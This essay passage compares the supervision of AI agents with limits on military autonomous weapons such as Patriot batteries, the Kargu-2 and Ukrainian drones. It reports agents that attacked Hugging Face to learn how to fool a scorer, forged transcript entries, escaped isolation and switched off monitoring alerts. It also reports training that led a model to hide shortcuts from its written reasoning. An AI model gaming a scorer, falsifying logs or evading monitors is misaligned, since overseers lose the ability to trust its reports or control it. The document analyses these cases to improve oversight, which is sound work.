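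OpenAI let three outsiders examine its agents' records: two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their six days of work at the company in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

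They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Agents that came across the board during the attack usually joined quickly, even though they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

The records also changed the account of the motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes how OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it into passing them. The two accounts call for different corrections, because protecting the answers better would do little about agents that faced an impossible task and wanted to deceive the scorer.

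The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate when each action took place. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' environments had been reset. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. They could make this estimate only because they had both the board's messages and the transcripts to compare.

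Some agents had also tampered with the evidence, which was a harder problem. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. At least a fifth of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in altering what their transcripts showed, and at least 96 transcripts, more than 7%, contained false entries about the commands agents had run. Every example the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones because good forgeries are hard to detect.

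The investigators could not read all this material themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model also used by about 5% of the agents in the incident. The reviewing agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which a reviewing agent had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

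The investigation left several questions unanswered. The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had withdrawn it, even from its own researchers, so nobody outside the company could test what the agents would have done with a task they could complete or a different instruction. The agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but both fell outside the period the investigators examined.

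OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, though the investigators reported that they had disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. Commenters on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* still objected to the word "independent", since OpenAI decides whether the same investigators will see the records next time. The Vincennes inquiry had a similar weakness, because the admiral who led it worked for the command responsible for the ship. METR now wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious.

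### Written reasoning as a log

Wijk and colleagues drew almost all their conclusions about the agents' motives from the agents' written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they act. This looks to a reviewer like the ideal log because it seems to give the reason for each decision, as if the crewman on the Vincennes had written down his thoughts while he watched the screen.

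Whether the text is accurate depends partly on how developers trained the model. In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, had mistakenly also been applied to the model's written reasoning (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026; accompanying post by Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). To estimate the effect, Google analyzed a small training run that was not part of any released model.

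Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it left about 11 unmentioned. By the end it was taking 126 and leaving about 46 unmentioned, roughly four times as many. A reviewer who searched the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have found fewer and thought the model was improving.

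In a comparable run without the pressure on the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop. But this was one small run, and the size of the effect may differ in larger models. Even before the training reduced these mentions, about one shortcut in nine was missing from the reasoning.

The result also shows that using a log for one purpose can make it less useful for others. Developers can try to correct a model by training it to avoid what reviewers dislike in its reasoning. If the model learns to leave things out, the reasoning becomes less useful for assigning blame or deciding how far to trust the model. Google gives this as a reason for not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning.

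Some researchers think a complete ban on training a model's reasoning goes too far. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Hugging Face investigation argues that the danger comes from rewarding a model for finishing a task while penalizing it for admitting how it did so. A separate stage of training that rewarded only clear reasoning would not create that conflict. The argument is plausible, but Google's run did not test it.

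A model may also be able to control its reasoning without any such training. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, can do this unusually well, and that nobody knew when Google released it because the relevant test did not yet exist. A model with this ability won't necessarily use it to mislead. In the Hugging Face incident, agents inclined to falsify their actions showed little tendency to falsify their reasoning, which is partly why the investigators learned so much.

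### Who writes the record

The engineer has several records of the same night, and the agent had a different degree of influence over each.

| Record | What produces it | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage service's access log | The service | Which key deleted which file, and when | Doesn't show why |
| Scaffold's list of commands | The program around the model | What the agent tried to do | The agent may be able to alter it if both run on one machine |
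| Written reasoning | The model | What the agent may have been considering | May omit or misstate the real cause |
| Morning summary | The model | What the engineer should look at first | Leaves out whatever the model left out |

A record deserves more trust when the machine under review could not have changed it. Some of OpenAI's agents altered logs they could reach inside their own environments, but investigators later read transcripts that were stored elsewhere. False entries still got into those transcripts because agents had interfered with the system that carried out their commands. Storing a log on another computer therefore protects it only if the information is correct when it arrives.

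Engineers can make later changes easy to detect by chaining the entries together. A *hash function* turns any text into a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Each entry e gets a code

h_n = H(h_(n−1), e_n)

calculated from the entry itself and the code before it. Changing entry 50 changes its code and every code after it. If a computer that the agent cannot reach keeps a copy of the latest code, a reviewer can recalculate the chain and see that somebody has altered it. The method does nothing about an entry that was false from the beginning, as the ones in the 96 transcripts were.

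A mechanism that checks the machine's actions before they happen can produce a better record. In his commentary for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli wants the outside mechanism that grants a weapon permission to be something "an after-action review can read". It would record every request it allowed or refused, whereas a list of completed actions omits the refused ones. For the storage agent, a program that checks every deletion could keep the same kind of record. It would still have to record the result from the service's reply, because a deletion it allowed might have failed.

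The agent's own account is still useful when there are outside records, because the engineer can compare the two, as the crew's testimony could be compared with the tapes. If the agent's summary lists 388 deleted files and the storage service counted 400, he knows he has to find out about the other 12, and he has 30 days to restore them.

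## How well the limits have held in war

Outsiders can't check an army's record the way the engineer can check his agent's summary against the storage service's count. Much of what the public knows about how well military limits work comes from inquiries into accidents. Two of the most useful inquiries concern aircraft that American Patriot batteries shot down by mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

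The Patriot is a ground-based missile system. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its software classifies them, and a small crew in a van can launch missiles at them. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. But its *rules of engagement*, the orders on when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons, let a battery defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

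### A Tornado coming home

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a British Tornado began descending toward an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a radio identification query and received no reply. The crew fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

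Both the crew and the Patriot had stayed within their limits. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board of inquiry found fault with the limits themselves. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado could meet them. The rules of engagement then allowed the crew to fire.

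Under one of the criteria, an aircraft that didn't answer the query looked more like a missile. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit, so the two men aboard didn't know they were failing to identify themselves.

The battery was also largely out of contact, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States rather than because of jamming. It could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly. It also suspected the poor connection was one reason the battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes might not have saved the Tornado, since a transponder without power may not answer any query.

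The sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The UK Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The crew might have had time to ask the neighboring battery what it could see if they had a minute, but not if they had ten seconds. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

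### Two batteries, one mistake

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes Central Command's account of an April 2 incident over central Iraq. Two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier when a Patriot battery mistook one for an Iraqi missile and alerted the command center, which recorded the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading toward it. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". The command center ordered two launches, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

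In this case the batteries had working links to their command center, and the links helped the error spread. A second battery's report is strong evidence only if the two batteries err independently, and it adds little if they share a flaw, as when a model checks its own work. Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators were fooled, but a shared flaw is plausible because Hawley reports that the Patriot's software had misclassified objects it tracked in tests before the war.

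### Why the crews believed the screen

Hawley traces both accidents to decisions made years earlier. When the Army introduced the Patriot in the early 1980s, crews controlled it largely by hand. Engineers added automation over the next two decades, until the crew's main job was to supervise the software. Developers knew about the misclassifications but did not fully fix them, and operators were never warned about them in training. The Army assumed that crews would catch the software's mistakes but never tested whether they could.

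Training made this less likely, because it taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied". The Army's board of inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

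The Army then tried to correct the problem by writing new software and adding a larger control post, modeled on the one in an Aegis cruiser, where more people could examine a track before anyone fired. In the 2006 trial of these changes, mistaken engagements like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent", and Hawley found that the request to release the software mostly left out the problems with operators. The Army had good records of the accidents and a correct diagnosis, but three years later it still had much the same problem.

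Air defenses have continued to hit friendly aircraft. In December 2024 an American cruiser shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, and both crew members ejected. On March 1, 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s without killing anyone. Four days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained the shootdown. Most suspicion fell on a Patriot battery, but anonymous officials blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet, so it is too early to count this as a third Patriot accident of the same kind.

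### Two in eleven, or two in 41,000

Whether the Patriot's limits worked in 2003 depends partly on what one counts.

| Measure | Result in Iraq |
|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles that threatened areas the Patriots defended | All 9 engaged, with no damage or deaths on the ground |
| US Patriot engagements | 2 of 11 hit friendly aircraft (18%) |
| Coalition flights | 2 of about 41,000 shot down by Patriots (0.005%) |

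The Defense Science Board judged the missile defense "a substantial success", but the Army considered the 18% unacceptable. Both judgments are reasonable. The Army's is more relevant to the argument from precedent, which depends on whether a limit kept unintended engagements to an acceptable level.

The board also explained why a system could be so reliable per flight and so unreliable per shot. Let F be the number of friendly flights, f the chance that a battery shoots down any one of them, and M the number of enemy missiles, all of which the batteries engage. The share of engagements that are mistakes is

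fF / (fF + M)

In Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and engaged nine enemy missiles, so friendly aircraft made up 18% of the total. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and nothing else had changed, the share would have been 0.2%. The Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack, in which nearly everything coming toward a battery is hostile. In Iraq, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The Pentagon later required a new review whenever a system's operating environment changes substantially, a rule meant for this kind of mismatch.

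### From controller to supervisor

The Patriot crews' experience was not unusual. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) draws on Bode's research with Tom Watts into air-defense systems, which 89 countries operate. Designers began automating these systems in the 1960s because low-flying anti-ship missiles left people too little time to respond. As automation increased, operators went from being active controllers to what Bode calls passive supervisors, who have little to do for hours and then a few seconds to judge a machine's recommendation.

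Bode argues that supervision became harder as supervisors were given less to do. A supervisor who has not been following the situation has to understand it at once, along with software too complex to follow. Keeping a person in or on the loop therefore doesn't guarantee much control. Bode adds that countries, by continuing to build and use such systems, have come to treat this weaker supervision as adequate without ever deciding that it should be.

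The research examined five disasters: the two Patriot accidents and the destruction of three airliners, including the one the USS Vincennes shot down. Cases chosen because they ended badly can show how supervision fails but not how often. A defender of these systems could reply that the incoming missile sets the time limit, and that a ship may sink if its crew takes a minute to think. That is a good reason to automate the defense, but an operator who has no time to act as a safeguard shouldn't be counted as one.

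### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Air-defense crews have a chance to intervene, but the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, might not allow anyone to. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the weapon against militias in March 2020. The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator.

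If the munitions did choose and strike targets that way, this would be one of the first known uses of an autonomous weapon against people. But even if they could attack without a link, the panel's account does not establish that any particular strike happened without an operator, or that such a strike killed anyone.

The manufacturer, STM, denies it. According to Bode, the company said that an operator fully performs the Kargu-2's missions. But before the panel's report, STM had advertised it as having "both autonomous and manual modes". The advertising makes the panel's description more credible, though companies exaggerate what their products can do, and the Kargu-2 could have been flown in manual mode in Libya.

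Settling the question would require the munition's settings, its video or the operator's testimony. Wreckage can identify the model but may not show which mode it was in, and the explosion destroys the munition's log. Bode found that many loitering munitions seem to have a similar unused capability, and warns that forces under pressure may eventually switch it on. Outsiders may again be unable to tell if they do.

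### What Ukraine's drones do under jamming

In Ukraine, where jamming is routine, the usual practice is more conservative. In August 2026, the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal reported on an account by Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment. He said many Ukrainian drones have a "target lock". The operator finds and marks a target, and the drone then tracks it and corrects its own course until it hits. If jamming cuts the video or control signal on the way, the attack continues.

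| Task | While the link works | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Operator | The drone keeps the one the operator marked |
| Tracking it and steering the last stretch | Software, with the operator watching | Software alone |
| Navigating without satellite signals | Operator | On some drones, software that compares camera images with satellite maps |
| Calling off the attack | Operator | Nobody |

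Such a drone is a semi-autonomous weapon under the US definition. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), an article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, similarly reports that people still fly the drones and neural networks guide the last part of the attack. The ten drones said to have searched for targets and struck by themselves would be an exception, but that claim is unverified.

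The delay between a person's decision and the strike is usually short. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away and flies at 20 metres per second arrives in 50 seconds. At the valley's rate of one civilian vehicle every ten hours, the chance of one turning up in that time is about 0.1%. Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, Operation Spiderweb, relied on a longer delay. 24 Kanal reports that drones hidden in trucks lost their signal, followed programmed routes and automatically hit the targets people had set for them.

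Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote in 2025 that this guidance raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%, the best-known figures for its effect. At the midpoints of these ranges, a force needs about seven drones per hit without the guidance and fewer than two with it. These round ranges look like estimates rather than counts of flights. Crews may also save the drones with guidance for clearer targets, which would make it look more effective than it is. Still, even half that improvement would explain why Ukraine wants it.

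A hit rate is also the wrong measure for the argument from precedent. It shows how often drones hit what operators marked, but not how often operators marked the right thing or how often a lock slipped from a tank to the car beside it. Suppose operators mark the wrong vehicle on 2% of 1,000 flights. If guidance raises the hit rate from 15% to 75%, wrongful strikes rise from three to 15. They remain 2% of all hits, so the guidance has made the weapon more effective without improving the operator's choice of target. Nobody appears to have published the number of strikes on things no operator selected, which would test the limit.

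Ukrainian manufacturers have another reason to automate besides jamming. A representative of one, Frontline Robotics, told Business Insider that autonomy lets one operator control more drones at a time. Ukraine's defense ministry says it has technology that automates up to 95% of the work of intercepting an enemy drone, so the operator only has to pick the target. An operator who picks targets for many drones at once could end up as hurried as a Patriot crew.

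### A review with no public cases

The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons is meant to catch problems before the weapons are used in war, but there is almost no public record of it. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through it. The Congressional Research Service likewise reported in a 2022 briefing that "no weapon system is known to have gone through" the process. When advocates asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons.

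The Congressional Research Service dropped that finding from its March 2026 edition and reports instead that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing autonomous weapons or already has them. The change does not show that a weapon has passed, failed or skipped the review.

An empty record could mean that the review discourages developers from proposing risky weapons, that they design weapons to fit the exempt categories, or that the reviews are secret. Only the first would count as success, and the public evidence isn't enough to distinguish it from the others. Congress should be able to tell them apart, because the Pentagon now has to send the congressional defense committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of these weapons through 2029. It also has to notify Congress whenever it waives the review for urgent military need.

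The pressure to field weapons faster is growing. In June 2026, the White House ordered an update to the directive and required yearly reviews to keep up with AI. In a letter to the defense secretary that month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a hurried revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's proposed budget would cut its operational test office, which judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, by two-thirds.

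On September 30 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes his plan to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", so that the people who fight with drones work directly with the people who build them. A memorandum of November 30 set deadlines of January 7, 2027, for nominating a commander and October 1 for the command to begin operating. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under the memorandum, the secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. Hegseth also issued guidance in November to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of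 recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes that process as historically lengthy.

Faster work is not necessarily less safe. The Patriot's misclassifications went uncorrected for years, and engineers who talked to crews every week might have fixed them sooner. But frequent changes are hard to reconcile with the directive's rule on substantial changes. A command that updates its drones every few weeks will need either to keep most updates too minor to count as substantial or to have that threshold moved.

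### What nobody has counted

Secrecy is the most obvious reason the evidence is thin. The Defense Science Board published a short summary of its Patriot study, but the full report is classified. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the Navy jet. After the Red Sea shootdown, the Navy released only summary details, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

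Nobody has published a count of near misses either, and the number of friendly aircraft shot down doesn't show how well human supervision worked. Suppose Patriot software wrongly labeled 100 friendly aircraft as missiles during the invasion, and crews held fire on 98 of them. Supervision would have worked very well, but two aircraft would still have been shot down. The same number would have been lost if the software had mislabeled only two and crews had fired on both, in which case supervision would have achieved nothing. The Senate's draft defense bill would create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association, but as of the summer its chances in the full Congress were uncertain.

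The known cases are hard to interpret because there are so few. If each of the 11 engagements had the same independent chance of being a mistake, two mistakes would give a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 52% for the true error rate. There is also no comparison group to show how the same war would have gone with Patriots under manual control, which might have saved three airmen or let a ballistic missile through.

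The record includes almost nothing about weapons that use the kind of model behind the engineer's agent. As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any of the most advanced commercial AI models in an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

### The reply from homing weapons

Defenders of the second premise can answer that two accidents in one campaign don't represent eighty years of use. Since Fido, armed forces have fired large numbers of torpedoes and missiles that nobody could steer after launch. Robert Work calls such weapons safe and reliable on the basis of this record. If bounded autonomy were unmanageable, commanders would have learned so long ago and stopped buying these weapons. The US government also argues that automatic identification and guidance can reduce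 civilian harm by making weapons more likely to hit their intended targets.

The reply is strong for weapons with narrow tasks. A heat-seeking missile receives one target from a person, has seconds or minutes to reach it, and can strike only once. Ukraine's target lock works the same way on a cheap drone, with a person choosing the target just before the machine takes over.

But the Patriot's interceptors were homing weapons too, and in 2003 they destroyed the aircraft that the crews had fired at. The mistake came earlier, when software misidentified the aircraft and people accepted the identification. The long success of homing weapons is therefore good evidence that a machine can carry out a person's choice of target without supervision, but much weaker evidence that it can make the choice. The engineer left his agent to decide which files nobody needs, and the Patriot's software is a better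 comparison for that part of the job than its missiles are.

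## Differences in the work and in who answers for it

The first premise of the argument from precedent is that a person grants authority to a machine and cannot step in later. This is true of the officer, who cannot call her munition back from the jammed valley. The engineer has arranged his evening so that he won't have to step in, but he still can, because the storage agent could ring the phone beside his bed while he sleeps.

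### Why nobody is watching

People leave agents alone partly to avoid interruptions and partly because agents do too much for anyone to check. Even if the engineer stayed at his desk, he couldn't properly approve 4,000 deletions, which would take him 11 hours at ten seconds each.

This second reason is a real obstacle, but it resembles a mass missile raid more than jamming. The crew of an Aegis ship in automatic mode are at their consoles with working equipment, but too much is happening at once. The military precedent for a busy user is therefore largely the record of air-defense crews, who often supervised badly, rather than that of homing weapons.

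Jamming also blocks every question, whereas a large workload only prevents the agent from asking about everything. Suppose the storage account will run out of space at four in the morning, which would stop the company's programs, and the only thing large enough to delete is the "old backup" folder. Let q be the chance that the engineer would object, a the chance that he would notice the problem when asked, H the harm he would prevent, and c the cost of waking him. The agent should ring him when

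qaH > c

If the records are worth $200,000, waking him costs $100, and he notices nine problems in ten, then it is worth waking him whenever the chance that he would object is above about 1 in 1,800. The officer can't get an answer however much she is willing to spend.

The weak point is a, which falls as the number of questions rises. Someone who gets forty calls a night will say yes without giving each one the thought they would give to a single call a month.

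### How people supervise agents

The best public data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed millions of interactions with Anthropic's models. Some came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the rest from customers who had built their own agents.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the company also notes that some users may have changed a default setting they disliked, and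 that experienced users may attempt harder jobs that need more correction.

Unlike the engineer who goes home, most of these people used agents for short turns. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted about 45 minutes or more. However, the data end in early 2026, and agents have since become able to do much longer jobs.

A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions by customers' own agents on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic says this is because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the data sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when none was involved.

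A user's approval may not show that they reviewed the request. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests and someone who clicks without reading approves 100%, so a high approval rate can't distinguish careful users from careless ones. Companies could test whether users are careful by occasionally inserting a fake request that anyone paying attention would refuse. The software developer Simon Willison writes that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behavior.

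An engineer can catch more of an agent's mistakes if the agent asks for approval less often. Suppose that 4 of the agent's 4,000 deletions are wrong, and that the agent flags 40 as doubtful, including 3 of the 4. If the engineer reads those 40 carefully and spots nine mistakes in ten, he will catch 2.7 on average. If he has to approve all 4,000 and stops reading them closely, so that he spots only one mistake in twenty, he will catch 0.2.

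This depends on the agent doubting the right files. An agent that has misunderstood what the company means by "backup" won't doubt any of them. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This suggests that the model can partly tell when it is unsure, but Anthropic warns that it may be asking at the wrong moments.

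### Necessity and convenience

Armed forces justify much of this autonomy by necessity, since an enemy could otherwise disarm their weapons by jamming the link.

The engineer's company could instead pay a colleague in another time zone to answer questions, hold the doubtful files until morning, or let the job take a week. A commander whose munition hits the wrong vehicle may be able to say that she had no better way to destroy the radar, but a company that loses its customers' records to save one night's wages can't use that defense, even if its agent had the same error rate as the munition.

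Whether a system needs to act alone depends only partly on whether its work is military or civilian. A commander can sometimes wait for the jamming to stop or send a crewed aircraft instead. An agent defending a company's network against an attack that spreads within seconds has as good a reason to act alone as a gun that shoots down rockets.

In both cases, nobody will review most of the machine's actions before they take effect. This weaker first premise is enough to justify fixing limits in advance, but not to justify substituting them for contact that a company could have kept. Anthropic advises governments to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require approval of every action. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit if governments followed this advice, but the advice is consistent with what happened to the Patriot crews, whose formal power to refuse a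 shot did little to protect the Tornado.

### What each machine can reach

The third premise was that the conditions behind the military limits also hold for AI agents. One condition is what kind of work the machine does and where.

Much of a loitering munition's safety comes from physical limits that its designers did not have to add. It has a library of targets, a map, a tank of fuel and one warhead. The officer wrote down the target library and the map, but nobody had to write rules forbidding the munition to make financial transactions, strike another continent or fly for days, because it has no means of doing any of them.

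An agent with a command line and an internet connection has few limits of that kind. It can send a request to a computer on the other side of the world in less than a second, so distance protects nobody. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofit groups brought against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, lists places that agents allegedly reached uninvited. They include a university's digital library in New Mexico, a government health database in Australia and the vote-count data of the state of Georgia. One agent allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These allegations are based on press reports, but nobody planning a software test could plausibly have listed all four places beforehand.

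AI agents' work is also open-ended. Software engineering made up nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample of customers' agents. Other actions included retrieving patients' medical records, trading cryptocurrency and moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory, though some of these may have been simulated. A weapon is approved for a particular use, but the same model can do all of these jobs, and its testers can't cover every job people will give it.

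On the other hand, most of what agents do is far less serious than a strike. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If irreversible actions were spread randomly across jobs, a job of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain jobs, which helps, because an engineer can often see beforehand that a job involves writing to customers.

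Agents can also multiply. Many already hand parts of a job to other agents, and Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law at the Speed of AI*, a proposal for legal controls on agents, that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data center. A munition is destroyed when it hits a vehicle, but if an agent has copied itself, destroying one copy leaves the others running, and stopping them all requires knowing where they are.

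### Rules written for weapons

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy was not meant for AI agents. It excludes cyberspace capabilities and systems that aren't weapons, as well as mines, unarmed platforms, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

The storage agent would fall outside the directive even if it worked for the Army, because it is not a weapon. If the Army rebuilt it to delete an enemy's files, it would probably still be exempt as a cyberspace capability. A reconnaissance drone that flies alone for nine hours is also exempt if it carries no weapon. However, the directive does cover some non-physical force, such as jamming by an autonomous weapon.

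Because of these exclusions, the directive's history contains no evidence about how its limits on time, area and targets would work for software. The exclusions don't show that officials considered and rejected such limits for software. Other rules, some of them secret, may govern military hacking.

The directive repeats five AI principles that the defense secretary adopted in 2020. They come closest to connecting the military's rules with the oversight of AI agents, because they are not worded only for weapons. One requires the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, which a company could meet with a good kill switch. Another requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within them. This is harder to meet, because a general agent is useful largely for jobs that nobody had defined when its developer tested it.

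### The case for software limits

A supporter of the precedent can reply that limits should work better for software than on a battlefield. If jamming makes a munition's position uncertain by 50 metres, the officer has to draw her boundary 50 metres inside the real one on every side. In a valley one kilometre wide, she loses a tenth of the width. A folder needs no such margin, because the storage service determines whether a file is inside it the same way every time.

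The engineer can also test the limit. Before he goes home, he can have a program send 10,000 forbidden requests and confirm that the service refuses all of them. Nobody can run that many live tests of whether a munition turns back at the edge of a valley. The engineer can also cancel a key within seconds and restore a deleted file, while the officer can do nothing comparable once the link is gone.

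The reply is right about the limits that a key can express, but a key only controls which requests the service will accept, and many harmful actions are requests it would accept. A key can restrict exactly which addresses an agent may email, and the agent could still send those customers something false and ruinous. Similarly, deciding whether a file is needed takes the same judgment however precisely the folder's boundary is defined.

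Exact enforcement also requires a mechanism that the agent can't interfere with. A munition can't change the boundaries an officer has drawn on a map, but OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July by bypassing controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI later reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Chip makers have begun to put controls further from the agent's reach. Blycha and colleagues describe an Nvidia system that uses separate hardware to quarantine an agent trying to leave its isolated environment.

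The engineer can set better limits than the officer, but he needs many more of them. If she forgets to write down a limit, the machine's fuel supply still restricts what it can do. He gets comparable protection only by blocking everything he hasn't expressly allowed, which makes the agent less useful and gives him a reason to allow a little more each month.

### Sparrow's argument

When a limit fails, somebody has to answer for the result. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that with a sufficiently autonomous weapon nobody fairly could. His argument runs roughly as follows:

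1. An army may fight only in ways that allow people to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If an autonomous weapon wrongly kills people, the candidates are its designers, the officer who sent it and the machine itself.
3. Blaming the designers is unfair if they warned the army of the risk, or if the machine has learned to make choices that they could neither control nor predict.
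4. Blaming the officer is unfair because her orders did not determine which targets the machine chose.
5. Blaming the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.
6. Therefore nobody is justly responsible, and the army should not use the weapon.

Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*. Sparrow had in mind machines that learn from experience and choose for reasons of their own. A Harpy doesn't qualify, because it matches signals to a fixed library. He compared these machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commander doesn't control everything they do, but too immature to bear the blame.

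The fourth premise is the most doubtful. An officer who launches a weapon she knows she can't predict has chosen to gamble, and people routinely blame each other for gambles. The law of negligence works on the same principle. As Blycha and colleagues explain it, a person has to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. An agent's unpredictability is therefore part of the risk its owner should have foreseen, and it doesn't excuse the owner for ignoring that risk.

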